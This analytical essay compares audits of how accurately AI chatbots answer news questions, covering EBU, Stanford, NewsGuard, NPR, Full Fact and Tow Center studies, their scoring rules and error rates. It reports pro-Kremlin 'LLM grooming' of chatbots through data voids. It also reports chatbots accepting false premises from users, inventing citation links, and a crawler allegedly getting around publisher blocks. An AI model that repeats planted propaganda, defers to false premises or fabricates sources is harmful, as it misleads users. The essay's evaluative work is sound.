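Each question received about 90 answers, so 9% means about eight faulty answers and 48% means about 43. Chance could easily explain the order within either list, but not the gap between them. An auditor who asked only the six hardest questions would have reported a rate of about 44%, compared with about 15% for the six easiest.

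The EBU thinks chatbots struggle with stories whose facts keep changing, timelines involving many actors, detailed figures, and subjects that require separating opinion from fact. Short questions can be hard for the same reasons. "Who is the Pope?" has a one-name answer, but it was not among the six easiest questions, probably because the answer had changed only weeks before the test.

The organizers had to coordinate 22 broadcasters, so they fixed the list of questions well before the chatbots answered them. The EBU warns that this makes the audit less likely to include stories that were developing quickly at the time. Chatbots do worse on such stories, so the 45% is probably lower than a rate for breaking news would be.

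Some of the fall from 51% to 37% between the BBC's two rounds may have come from easier questions rather than better chatbots. The BBC chose its first set of questions closer to the test, so that set probably contained more developing stories, which are harder to answer correctly.

The EBU's rate is most informative about popular questions on long-running international stories, and less so about local news, which the broadcasters covered only in their optional custom questions. Norway's NRK reported that a chatbot refused to answer a question about the Frosta case, one of the country's biggest stories of the year, in which patients in a small town accused their doctor of abuse. The EBU suspects that the subject of abuse triggered the chatbot's safeguards.

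### Removing the options and adding a false premise

The EBU's questions differ in subject as well as wording, so comparing them cannot show how much the wording matters. The Stanford team ran two experiments that come closer to isolating its effect.

On 6 April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues gave six chatbots the day's questions twice, once with five options and once with none, which produced 850 pairs of answers. Three AI judges compared each free-form answer with the answer key and accepted any wording that meant the same thing. Accuracy was 86.9% with the options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on the judge. Removing the options therefore raised the error rate from about 13% to about 29%.

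Lucky guesses explain only part of the 16-point difference. A chatbot that answered 71% of the questions correctly and guessed at random among five options on the rest would score about 77%, a gain of six points. The other ten points probably come from information in the options. For example, a list of five dates shows that the answer is a date, and the chatbot can search for each one.

The loss in accuracy ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, but the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same. An auditor who only wants to know which chatbot is best can therefore use multiple choice, at least on questions like these. But the format does affect the error rate. If accuracy on the audit's main two-week test had fallen by the same 16 or 17 points, the error rate would have been about 28% instead of 12%, close to the 30% that Forum AI found with a different method.

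For the other experiment, the team took questions from the US & Canada service over four days and changed one fact in each. One concerned an avalanche near Lake Tahoe that killed nine people, whom the BBC article described as six friends and three mountain guides. The altered question was who the six *survivors* were, and one of the options was the description of the victims. All five descriptions offered add up to nine people, so none can be a group of six. The right choice was a sixth option, that there was not enough information to answer.

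Four chatbots each received 100 of these questions. On the unaltered questions, they had scored between 88% and 96%.

| Chatbot | Chose the right option | Flagged or corrected the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

GPT-5 did barely better than random guessing, which would score about 17%. Suzgun and colleagues think this is because the chatbot accepts the user's version of events, searches for pages that fit it, and then builds an answer from those pages.

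The two columns show very different error rates for the same answers. Claude chose a wrong option 54% of the time but failed to notice the false premise only 22% of the time. The right-hand column is probably the better guide for ordinary users, because real conversations have no answer options and a user who is told that the question contains a mistake is much better off than one who gets a confident answer. Even by that measure, GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

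Some of the alterations would also do less harm than others. In another question, the team attributed a 53% figure from the Center for Progressive Reform to the Heritage Foundation. A user who believed this would be wrong only about the source.

The team calls these results suggestive because they rest on 100 English questions per chatbot and one way of inserting errors. People do misremember the news, but nobody has shown that their mistakes resemble the ones the team inserted.

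### Two tests of the Pravda network

The largest disagreement between audits of false claims concerns the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) first reported this finding, along with NewsGuard's view that the network aims to influence chatbots more than to persuade readers directly. Other researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

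*LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested the idea by putting 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok from Manchester and Bern on 22 April 2025, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each city. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim.

Five of the 13 questions used claims from NewsGuard's report, such as that Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's social network, Truth Social. Three were about well-known falsehoods that major news outlets had debunked, such as that NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine. The other five were based on obscure stories from Pravda sites, such as one claiming that the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

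The wording probably matters most. All 13 questions are neutral, like NewsGuard's innocent prompts, whereas NewsGuard's regular audits also use leading and malign ones. If NewsGuard's March test used equal numbers of each kind, and its innocent prompts also produced a rate of 5%, the other two kinds would have had to average 47% to produce 33% overall. That is plausible, since Mistral's chatbot repeated false claims about the Iran war after 60% of leading prompts and 80% of malign ones. Both Pravda results could therefore be right.

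The tests differed in other ways too.

- **Instructions.** Alyukov and colleagues asked for a yes or no, then an explanation, then a list of sources with links. This may have made the chatbots check more carefully than they would for an ordinary user.
- **Chatbots.** NewsGuard's audits at the time covered ten or eleven chatbots. The four in the April test did not include Perplexity or Pi, which had two of the highest rates in NewsGuard's August 2025 edition.
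- **Caveats.** Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer as a failure only if it confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.
- **Repetition.** Each chatbot in the April test answered every question eight times.

How audits treat disclaimers probably explains only a few percentage points of the difference in error rates. In a 2024 audit of Russian falsehoods, NewsGuard counted 181 of 570 answers (31.75%) as repeating the claim, including 29 that carried a disclaimer. Not counting those 29 as repeats would have lowered the rate to 26.7%. If disclaimers were about as common in the March 2025 test, the same change would have lowered its rate from 33% to about 28%.

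The choice of chatbots matters more. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. The other three chatbots together gave seven, about 2% of their 312 answers.

The 416 answers also contain less information than their number suggests, because ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok reached a different verdict only 3–4% of the time when asked the same question again. The 5% effectively rests on 13 questions, and a few harder ones could have changed it a lot. Gemini's verdicts differed 17% of the time on average, which is a reason for caution about audits that ask each question once.

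### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute chatbots' citations of Pravda sites to "data voids," topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a topic finds mostly poor pages and answers from those. On this account, a chatbot can repeat propaganda even if no propagandist targeted it.

The chatbots linked to Pravda sites in 34 answers, or 8%. All 34 were replies to the narrower questions, where the network's pages had little competition, rather than to the three questions about well-known falsehoods. Only four used the links to support a false claim. Of the other 30, ten said that reports about the claim conflicted, and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation.

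The researchers argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all types of question. They acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids but think that Pravda's output is too indiscriminate for this to be its strategy. Their test seems too strict, because a network that publishes millions of articles on every subject will fill many data voids without targeting them, and the void then explains why the chatbot uses its pages. Lawfare, a national security publication, has published the argument that state propaganda outlets optimize their material for search engines, often mainly to reach AI models.

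Copilot alone gave 28 of the 34 citations. It cited Pravda sites in all eight of its answers to three of the questions. This does not fit The Decoder's report that Copilot had stopped quoting the network directly in March, though it may have stopped only for some queries.

NewsGuard and its critics agree more about why chatbots make these errors than their headline rates suggest. In its August 2025 report, as quoted by TechBriefly (2025), NewsGuard also complained that chatbots run into "data voids where only the malign actors offer information". They disagree more about how often an ordinary user would reach one. Alyukov and colleagues think this is rare, because the user must ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic and the chatbot's safeguards must then fail. NewsGuard defends its loaded prompts by saying that people really do ask such questions.

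Later research supports the idea that coverage matters. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues tested AI models on false narratives that had little credible coverage. According to *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the models rejected 93% of the narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had, so they failed on 7% and 24% respectively. Fact-checkers may choose claims that are easier to refute, which would account for some of the gap. Even so, an auditor who takes claims from published fact-checks should expect a much lower error rate than one who picks claims nobody has checked.

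### NPR's test of chatbots and search engines

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard ran a test that falls between these two designs. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. For each one, the researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading question, but no malign prompt. Six chatbots answered all 30 questions in English.

NPR checked whether each of the 180 answers began with an accurate verdict, analysed the claim or its sources accurately at any point, and reached the right conclusion. An answer that did all three counted as a debunk, one that did none was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled". NPR reports that about three-quarters of the answers were debunks. Abu-Fadel reports that 12 answers, or 7%, failed to challenge the claim at all, which leaves roughly 33 muddled answers.

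An auditor could therefore report a rate of 7% or about 25% from this test. The lower figure is close to the 5% from Manchester and Bern, and both include only answers that accept the falsehood outright. The higher figure is close to the "over 28%" in NewsGuard's January 2026 edition, although that edition also used malign prompts.

A muddled answer can mislead even if it includes a caveat. NPR asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals in 2025 had stayed in the country illegally. Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The story came from a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI said in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it had found no official confirmation. Wack told NPR that a caveat is better than none, but that he doubted its value if users have to scroll past several repetitions of the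 claim to find it.

In the NPR test, every chatbot rejected the premise of one leading question, which asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. GPT-5 accepted most of the false premises in the Stanford experiment. The two tests differed in products and dates, but also in the kind of falsehood they used. News outlets and fact-checkers had months to rebut some of the narratives in the NPR test, whereas the Stanford team invented its errors, so no web page could correct them directly.

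NPR also compared the chatbots with four search engines, a baseline that the EBU and Stanford audits lack. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. Of 120 pages, 18 failed, or 15%, about twice the chatbots' rate of complete failure. This rule favored the search engines, because a page with one sound link passed even if a user would have clicked on another. AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than the links beneath them, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the claims for which they appeared. The exact rates are uncertain because the test covered only 15 narratives, but the comparison suggests that a chatbot's error rate doesn't measure the harm it adds, since search engines also return falsehoods.

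### Contested civic questions

Forum AI's questions focus on subjects that voters argue about, but this seems to have made little difference to the rate of factual errors. Forum AI found errors in about one in three answers on topics relevant to the midterms, including Iran and the economy, compared with about 30% of all answers. Error rates varied far more between chatbots, from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok.

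However, contested subjects give a chatbot more chances to fail on neutrality or choice of sources. An answer about gun regulation can easily show a partisan lean, while one that names the World Cup's host countries hardly can. A strict composite rule will therefore raise the error rate much more on political questions than on simple factual ones, which helps explain why the rate for elections reached 90%. Forum AI's figures apply to people who ask about divisive American issues and would overstate the problem for someone who wants a football result.

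Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, also chose civic subjects but got a milder result. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of its benchmark, staff put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* lists five models, so the full schedule would have produced about 7,700 answers. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support. Staff scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation.

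Full Fact calls the overall picture mixed, which is not clear from the Disrupts headline. The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. They did worse when a policy or figure had changed, and sometimes gave the old one as current. They also presented one UK nation's rules as if they applied across the UK. A reader in Scotland could get the law wrong by following an answer that was accurate for England.

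Asking the same question every day also shows that an answer can be wrong one day and right the next, which most other audits miss. A chatbot's result in an audit that asks each question only once therefore depends partly on luck. But Full Fact's 22 questions cover too few subjects to represent everything that people in Britain ask about public life.

Full Fact's results were less reassuring when it started from rumours instead. In August 2026, it published an analysis of what chatbots had told people about false claims in circulation, and counted 39 major errors over five months. Earlier cases included Grok's claim that footage of a fire in Glasgow showed an incident in Tel Aviv. Fact-checkers came across these errors in their work, and there is no total number of answers to compare them with, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. They do show that a chatbot can correctly answer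 a standard question about voter ID and still be wrong about a video that appeared that morning.

### What people ask chatbots about the news

To combine these results into one error rate for news, an auditor would need to know how often people ask each kind of question. There is little evidence on this. The EBU's questions come from real searches, but people may phrase questions differently for a chatbot than for a search engine. The EBU says its questions broadly match three of the top five news uses of AI in a 2025 Reuters Institute report: asking follow-up questions, getting summaries and making stories easier to understand.

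The broadcasters started a new conversation for every question, so their audit doesn't closely reflect conversations in which users challenge an answer or ask follow-up questions. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer if the user asks them to look at the evidence again. Audits that ask each question only once may overstate the errors that persistent users end up with, though most people probably don't ask twice.

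User surveys don't establish how often chatbots get news questions wrong either. Suzgun and colleagues cite one in which about half of the American adults who get news from chatbots said they had come across information they believed was inaccurate. That figure is a share of people rather than answers, and it leaves out errors that users didn't notice.

The missing figures can make a large difference. GPT-5 was wrong on 12% of the Stanford team's ordinary questions and 81% of the altered ones. Grok 4 was wrong on 4% and 30%. If one news question in ten contained a mistake like those in the altered questions, GPT-5's overall error rate would be about 19% and Grok 4's about 7%. If the share were one in a hundred, the rates would hardly change. The AI companies could measure this share from their own logs. OpenAI publishes error rates for typical ChatGPT conversations but doesn't report news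 questions separately.

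## Which outlets are used and how sourcing errors are counted

An auditor who checks sources must first decide what counts as a good one. The Tow Center's test used the narrowest definition, the original article at its original URL. In *Tow Center's Latest Report on AI Search Engines*, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) argue that AI search tools repackage the news themselves and cut off traffic to the websites that produced it. The researchers wanted to know whether the tools could at least identify those websites.

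The researchers chose 20 publishers, picked ten articles at random from each and copied an excerpt from every article. In February 2025 they gave the 200 excerpts to eight chatbots and asked for the headline, original publisher, publication date and link, for a total of 1,600 queries.

According to Columbia Journalism Review, the researchers graded each reply on whether it had the right article, publisher and link. A reply with all three was "correct", and one that got some right but left others out was "correct but incomplete". A reply that mixed right and wrong details was "partially incorrect", and one with nothing right was "completely incorrect". Two other grades covered replies that gave no information and publishers that block the chatbot's crawler.

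The chatbots together gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 replies and never declined to answer. The error rates are shares of all queries, including those a chatbot declined. Copilot declined more queries than it answered, so its error rate would have been below 50% even if all its answers had been wrong.

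These are poor results, but the queries tested only whether chatbots could identify sources, not whether they reported the news accurately. A chatbot could fail all 200 queries and still correctly report who had won an election, or identify all the articles correctly but misreport their contents. The 60% is an error rate for identifying sources, so it can't be compared with the 12% from the Stanford audit or the EBU's 20% for accuracy.

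Few people paste a paragraph into a chatbot to find its source, and the researchers acknowledge that their design may not reflect typical use. They wanted a task that is easy for a search engine, so they used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results. This choice makes the chatbots' failures harder to excuse, but it also guaranteed that Google would succeed, so the test does not show how far chatbots trail a search engine on an ordinary sample of excerpts.

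The test is more informative about links. Of Grok 3's 200 citations, 154 led to error pages, and Grok often found the right article but invented its URL. More than half of Gemini's replies had a broken or fabricated link. These faults would matter in an ordinary answer too, because a reader who clicks the link can't reach the article.

### The EBU's rule

The EBU's graders instead checked whether the cited pages supported the chatbot's claims. An answer could pass no matter which outlets it cited, but it failed automatically if it had no link to a specific page.

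Under these two rules, 848 of the 2,709 answers had a significant sourcing issue. The rate ranged from 14% to 51% across broadcasters. Some of the faults were the kind the Tow Center had found. Norway's NRK received links from Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT to pages that had never existed, some apparently on its own site. NRK worried that readers would think it had quietly removed articles on polarizing subjects.

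Other faults were less obvious. Finland's Yle complained of "ceremonial citations", which make an answer look well researched but do not support it. Perplexity gave NRK 19 links in an answer about the Myanmar earthquake but referred to only three of them in the text, so a reader who wanted to check the death toll would have had to guess which page to open.

The Tow Center and the EBU treat missing links differently. The Tow Center counted a reply with the right article and publisher but no link as incomplete rather than wrong. ChatGPT gave such a reply about a San Francisco Chronicle article, and the EBU would have failed it.

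### Gemini and the wording of the prompt

Gemini produced 483 (57%) of the 848 answers that had a significant sourcing issue. Such an issue appeared in 72% of Gemini's answers, compared with 24% of ChatGPT's and 15% of both Copilot's and Perplexity's.

The EBU attributes this mostly to two faults. Gemini gave no direct link in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it credited an outlet, with a phrase such as "according to RTVE and other sources", but linked to a different outlet or to nothing. No other chatbot did this in more than 4% of its answers. The two figures add up to 96%, well above 72%, so many answers must have had both faults.

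Missing links account for about 284 answers, a third of all the significant sourcing issues in the audit. If the EBU had not automatically failed answers without links, Gemini's rate could have fallen as low as 29%, depending on how many of those answers had other sourcing faults. Gemini would still have had the worst rate of the four assistants. The BBC's results also suggest that missing links were only part of the problem. Only one answer in the BBC's set lacked a direct link, yet 47% of Gemini's answers there had significant sourcing issues.

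The other habit may be largely due to the instruction at the start of every prompt, such as "Use NPR sources where possible". The EBU suspects that Gemini responded to it by mentioning the broadcaster without using its articles. In one answer to NPR, Gemini introduced most of the text as "drawn from NPR sources" but listed 11 sources, none of them from NPR.

A Canadian audit supports this explanation. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) asked chatbots with web search about 140 Canadian news articles from February 2026. Without being told to cite anyone, Gemini named a Canadian outlet in the text of only 2% of its answers. When asked for sources, the chatbots named a Canadian outlet in 74% (Grok) to 97% (Claude) of answers. The two audits tested different versions of Gemini about nine months apart, but the contrast is large enough to suggest that Gemini rarely credits outlets by name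 unless someone mentions them.

Ordinary users seldom begin a question this way, so they would probably see far fewer false credits than the 54% implies. In the EBU's defence, the behaviour is a real fault, because the other three chatbots received the same instruction and almost never responded like this. The words "where possible" also left Gemini free to say that it had found nothing suitable.

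The instruction led to errors by other chatbots too. Georgia's GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's website, 1tv.ge, and concluded that, according to 1tv.ge, he had not. Perplexity also wrongly told Portugal's RTP that RTP had no articles on why people hate Tesla. These errors would have been very unlikely if the broadcasters had asked their questions without the instruction.

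However, the instruction may also have improved some answers by steering chatbots toward professional reporting and away from weaker pages, so overall it could have raised or lowered the 45% figure. The broadcasters could have measured this effect by asking some of the questions both with and without the instruction.

### The 45% without sourcing

The rates for the five criteria show only that, without sourcing, the EBU's headline rate would lie between 20%, the rate for accuracy alone, and 45%. The EBU's ranking of questions leaves out sourcing issues, so it narrows the range. The rates for the six hardest and six easiest questions add up to 354 percentage points. Each of the other 18 questions must have a rate between 18%, the highest among the easiest six, and 38%, the lowest among the hardest six.

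Each question received about the same number of answers, so the rate for all 30 must be at least

(354 + 18 × 18) / 30 ≈ 23%

and at most

(354 + 18 × 38) / 30 ≈ 35%.

If the missing 18 rates were spread evenly between the two limits, the overall rate would be about 29%.

Between 10 and 22 points of the 45% therefore come from answers whose only significant fault was their sourcing, or about a fifth to a half of all the answers that failed. Some of these answers cited pages that did not support them, and others, like Gemini's correct answer about Türkiye and the EU, had no links.

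### Full marks for any source

The Stanford audit gave credit for a right answer from any source. Claude and GPT-4o mini never cited the BBC, and GPT-5 cited it in only 0.2% of its answers, yet GPT-4o mini got 69% of the questions right and GPT-5 got 85%. Suzgun and colleagues take this as a sign that the answers were reliably available elsewhere. That seems fair for Claude, but GPT-4o mini's score is weaker support.

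The Stanford team also counted links but did not include them in the error rate. It had told the chatbots to cite any sources they consulted. Gemini 3 Flash gave at least one link in 98.3% of its answers and Gemini 3 Pro in only 84.7%, yet both were among the three most accurate chatbots. GPT-5 gave links in 97.8% of its answers and ranked fifth in accuracy. Across the six chatbots, the correlation between linking and accuracy was weak (0.31) and could easily be due to chance.

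These figures make it possible to apply part of the EBU's rule to the Stanford answers. On average, the chatbots gave no link in about 8% of them. If each of those counted as a failure, the Stanford error rate would rise from 12% to as much as 20%, depending on how many of the unlinked answers were already counted as wrong. The full rule would raise it further by also counting answers whose links don't support them, but nobody checked the links in the other 92%.

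The table shows how three audits would treat the same faults, going by their stated rules.

| What the chatbot does | Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar | EBU, sourcing only | Suzgun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right answer with no link | Incomplete, not wrong | Significant issue | Correct |
| Gives the right answer with a link to an error page | Partially incorrect | Probably a significant issue | Correct |
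| Gives the right answer with a link to a republished copy | Partially incorrect | Passes if the copy supports the answer | Correct |
| Repeats a wrong figure from the page it links to | Not tested | Passes, but may fail on accuracy | Wrong |

USA Today blocks ChatGPT's crawler, but in the Tow Center's test ChatGPT cited Yahoo News's republished copy of a USA Today article. A reader would have learned the same facts from either page, but USA Today lost the visit and failed to keep its work out of ChatGPT's answers. Whether an audit should count this as an error depends on whether it is meant to protect readers or publishers.

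### Outlets that count against an answer

Forum AI checks whether the cited outlet is suitable, which the other audits mostly don't do. Its AI judges mark an answer down for relying on foreign state-controlled media, even if the cited page supports the chatbot's claim. Forum AI found such a source in 51% of ChatGPT's answers and 44% of Grok's on foreign policy. ChatGPT cited Russia's RT when asked why the American left criticizes Donald Trump.

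One of the EBU's examples shows how much this standard differs from the others. Belgium's RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, and Gemini answered from two Kremlin pages and one from the Russian embassy in Ireland. RTBF's journalist objected that these pages don't mention the two constitutional changes that allowed Putin to stay in office. If the dates are all right and the links support them, the answer would get full marks against an answer key, but the EBU could still fault it for missing context. Forum AI would probably fault it for its sources, before considering what it left out.

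The rule could greatly change a composite rate. Forum AI found factual errors in about 30% of answers and state-controlled sources in about 15%, so between about 30% and 45% of answers had at least one of these faults. If Forum AI also failed every answer that cited a commercial source, its error rate would be above 45% overall and at least 74% for Grok.

Whether citing a state outlet should count as an error is less clear. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, counted such citations without grading the answers for accuracy. ISD asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 15 questions about the war in Ukraine, each in five languages. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited a source that ISD attributed to the Russian state (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*).

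The share depended on how the question was worded, as it did in NewsGuard's audits. It was 11% for neutral questions, 18% for questions that assumed a pro-Russian view and 24% for questions that demanded material to support one. One of the questions demanding such material asked for sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks in Europe. A chatbot that answers it with a Russian government report might be repeating propaganda or might be showing the user who makes the accusation, and counting links does not distinguish between the two. In the Manchester and Bern test of Pravda claims, most of the answers that linked to the Pravda network did not use it to support a false claim.

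Lists of bad outlets also miss some of the material they are meant to catch. In answers in Italian, Spanish and German, ChatGPT cited an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes through a link to an Azerbaijani website that had reposted it. ISD's analysts recognized the article, but an automatic check of web addresses would have missed it. Grok linked to posts on X by pro-Russian influencers, and its rate would have been higher if ISD had included them in its definition.

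Under the Stanford rules, the choice of outlet does not affect the score. The outlets GPT-4o mini cited most for Arabic questions included Al Jazeera and RT's Arabic service, and an answer taken from RT earned the same credit as one taken from the BBC.

### Crawler blocks, lawsuits and licences

A chatbot can cite only what it can reach, and publishers and AI companies both influence what that includes. A publisher can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, but the file has no legal force and a company can ignore it. The publisher can also sue, or sell a licence that gives the company direct access to its articles.

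The BBC blocks many AI crawlers, and the effect varies by product. *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a study in which the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put 100 AI-generated news queries to four products in October and November 2025. The BBC did not appear in ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers. It was the top news source in Perplexity, with 31% of the links to news outlets, and in AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, with 41%.

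Google's two products differ because publishers can keep their articles out of Gemini without affecting their place in Google Search, but at the time they could not do the same for AI Overviews. Perplexity's use of the BBC is harder to explain. The infrastructure company Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around blocks. Perplexity says it respects robots.txt and has updated its agreements with outside crawling companies so they do too.

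Even this count depends on the unit. IPPR's *Revealed*, the think tank's own announcement, says that AI Overviews used the BBC for 52.5% of queries. The 41% figure comes from the same searches but counts links instead of answers. Google produced an overview for only 61 of the 100 queries, and 52.5% matches 32 out of 61, so the BBC would have appeared for about a third of all the queries.

Licensing deals may lead chatbots to cite an outlet more often or identify its articles more accurately, but the evidence is mixed. The Guardian, which has a deal with OpenAI, was the most-cited news source in ChatGPT, with 27% of news links. Its share was even larger in Gemini (37%), which an agreement with OpenAI cannot explain. In the Tow Center's test, Time, which has deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that chatbots identified most accurately. The San Francisco Chronicle is covered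 by its owner Hearst's deal with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of its ten excerpts.

A chatbot may fail to find an article even when the publisher allows it to crawl the site. None of the 20 publishers blocked Copilot, which had the highest rate of declined answers. Ten allowed Gemini's crawler, but Gemini gave only one completely correct answer in the whole test. Perplexity Pro identified nearly a third of the 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked it. The researchers had expected chatbots to decline in such cases, so even a correct answer could be grounds for complaint. Some of the text may have come from legitimate copies elsewhere.

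The EBU's broadcasters had suspended their blocks, so the chatbots had better access to those broadcasters' reporting than usual, but the Stanford team left the BBC's restrictions in place. Chatbots that obeyed those restrictions had to find each fact outside the article the question came from, and Suzgun and colleagues say this gave an advantage to companies with more permissive crawling. Grok, which cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, was the second most accurate chatbot. This comparison is rough, partly because Gemini's citations were redirect links, so the researchers could not count many of the underlying pages.

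A broadcaster that lifted its blocks on chatbots could not be sure they would use its work. Radio-Canada found that 58% of the 108 sources ChatGPT gave it were Wikipedia pages. The EBU thinks this may be because Radio-Canada's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. Wikipedia often summarizes news reports, so the answers may have relied on journalism indirectly, with a greater risk of old or garbled details.

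Paywalls seem to make little difference to what a chatbot can report. Bridgman and Owen found that chatbots covered the content of 64% of paywalled articles and 70% of free ones, mostly because another outlet had published the same story for free. The chatbots linked to a Canadian news site in 52% of all answers but named a Canadian outlet in the text of only 28%. An auditor could therefore report that chatbots fail to credit Canadian journalism in 48% of answers, if links count as credit, or in 72%, if only names in the text do. Publishers might care more about links, which bring visitors, while readers might care more about names, which tell them whose reporting they are reading.

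### How often citations support the answer

These counts of outlets and links don't show whether the cited pages support the chatbot's claims. The largest recent test of this used general knowledge questions instead of news. Oumi, an AI startup, collected Google's AI Overviews in late 2025 and again in early 2026. It saved the pages each one cited and used AI models to judge whether the answer was correct and whether the pages supported each sentence.

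Search Engine Land reports that the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews rose from 85% to 91% in a sample of 4,326 SimpleQA searches after Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers that the cited pages did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

By these figures, the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% (0.85 × 0.63) to about 40% (0.91 × 0.44). An auditor who counted only wrong answers would report that the error rate fell from 15% to 9%, while one who also counted answers without full support as errors would report that it rose from about 46% to about 60%.

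Oumi's standard is strict, since an answer can count as "not fully supported" if the cited page lacks one detail. The EBU audit's sourcing error rate also depends on strictness, rising from 31% to 56% when minor issues are counted. Oumi's later figure is also 56%, but this is a coincidence, since the EBU tested other products and counted missing links as errors.

Unsupported statements are also a problem in medicine, where mistakes are more dangerous than in trivia. Suzgun and colleagues cite research in which 30–50% of individual statements in answers to medical questions may have lacked adequate support from their sources. The share of answers with at least one such statement would be higher.

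No one has run a check like Oumi's on the Stanford answers. If their links were as weak as those in the Gemini 3 overviews, only about 39% of the answers would be both correct and fully supported (0.88 × 0.44), and counting the rest as errors would raise the error rate from 12% to 61%. The true error rate is probably lower, because a reply to a multiple-choice question makes fewer claims that could lack support than a search summary does.

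## Who scores the answers, and how consistently

In the EBU's audit, 23 groups of journalists graded answers to the same 30 questions from the same four chatbots. One group found significant issues in 26% of its answers and another in 67%. That 41-point gap is about as wide as the gap between the EBU's headline rate and the 5% from the Manchester and Bern test of Kremlin-linked claims.

The graders may account for some of the difference in reported error rates. The main audits use very different graders, and only two publish a figure for how well their graders agree.

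| Audit | Who scores | Published agreement | Further checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | 271 journalists, grading answers collected by their own broadcaster | None in its account of the method | Project teams review every significant issue |
| NewsGuard | In-house analysts | None on its public method pages | Several layers of editing |
| Forum AI | AI judges | 86% agreement with an expert consensus | Experts decide the hardest cases |
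| Stanford, multiple choice | A program with an answer key | Not applicable | Researchers looked for faults in the key |
| Stanford, open answers | Three AI models | Kappa of 0.915 | None by humans yet |

### Twenty-three groups of journalists

Each group graded about 118 answers. Even if every group had applied the same standard to answers of the same quality, their results would have differed by chance. With a true rate of 45%, about 95% of groups would have reported a rate within nine percentage points of it (1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 118) ≈ 0.09). The third column below shows the same calculation for the other criteria, and the last column shows the ranges that the EBU published.

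| Significant issues with | All answers | Expected from chance alone | Lowest and highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 45% | 36–54% | 26–67% |
| Sourcing | 31% | 23–40% | 14–51% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% | 13–27% | 8–40% |
| Context | 14% | 8–20% | 4–24% |
| Opinion and fact | 6% | 2–11% | 1–17% |
| Editorialization | 6% | 1–11% | 2–15% |
| Direct quotations, where present | 12% | 3–22% | 2–25% |

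Quotations are the only item for which chance could explain nearly all of the spread between groups. Journalists check a quotation by comparing it with the source word by word, which leaves little room for some to be stricter than others. But each group had only about 46 answers with quotations, so only large differences between graders would have been distinguishable from chance.

The two extremes also give a crude estimate of how much of the overall spread is due to chance. In 23 draws from a bell curve, the highest and lowest are on average about 3.9 standard deviations apart, so a range of 41 points implies a standard deviation of about 10.6. Chance alone would produce about 4.6. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so chance accounts for roughly a fifth of the variance between groups. The spread also makes the 45% less precise than 2,709 answers would suggest. If the 23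 groups were a random sample of broadcasters, the margin of error on the 45% would be about four points either way, not two.

Some of the remaining differences are in the answers themselves. The EBU counted answers with no direct link by searching the text for "http", a test that doesn't depend on the grader. It found that such answers were significantly less common in English. Georgia's GPB reported that most of its answers drew on English-language summaries even though the prompts asked for GPB's own site. Chatbots may also handle some languages better than others, and some broadcasters' websites are easier for them to read.

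How strictly journalists score answers probably matters too. Copilot told RTBF that the spread of bird flu was "worrying", and RTBF's journalist objected that, without an explanation of how people catch the virus, the word would cause anxiety. Another newsroom might have let it pass. The EBU accepts that differences in how broadcasters applied the scale probably contributed, and it warns that it did not design the audit to compare countries or languages.

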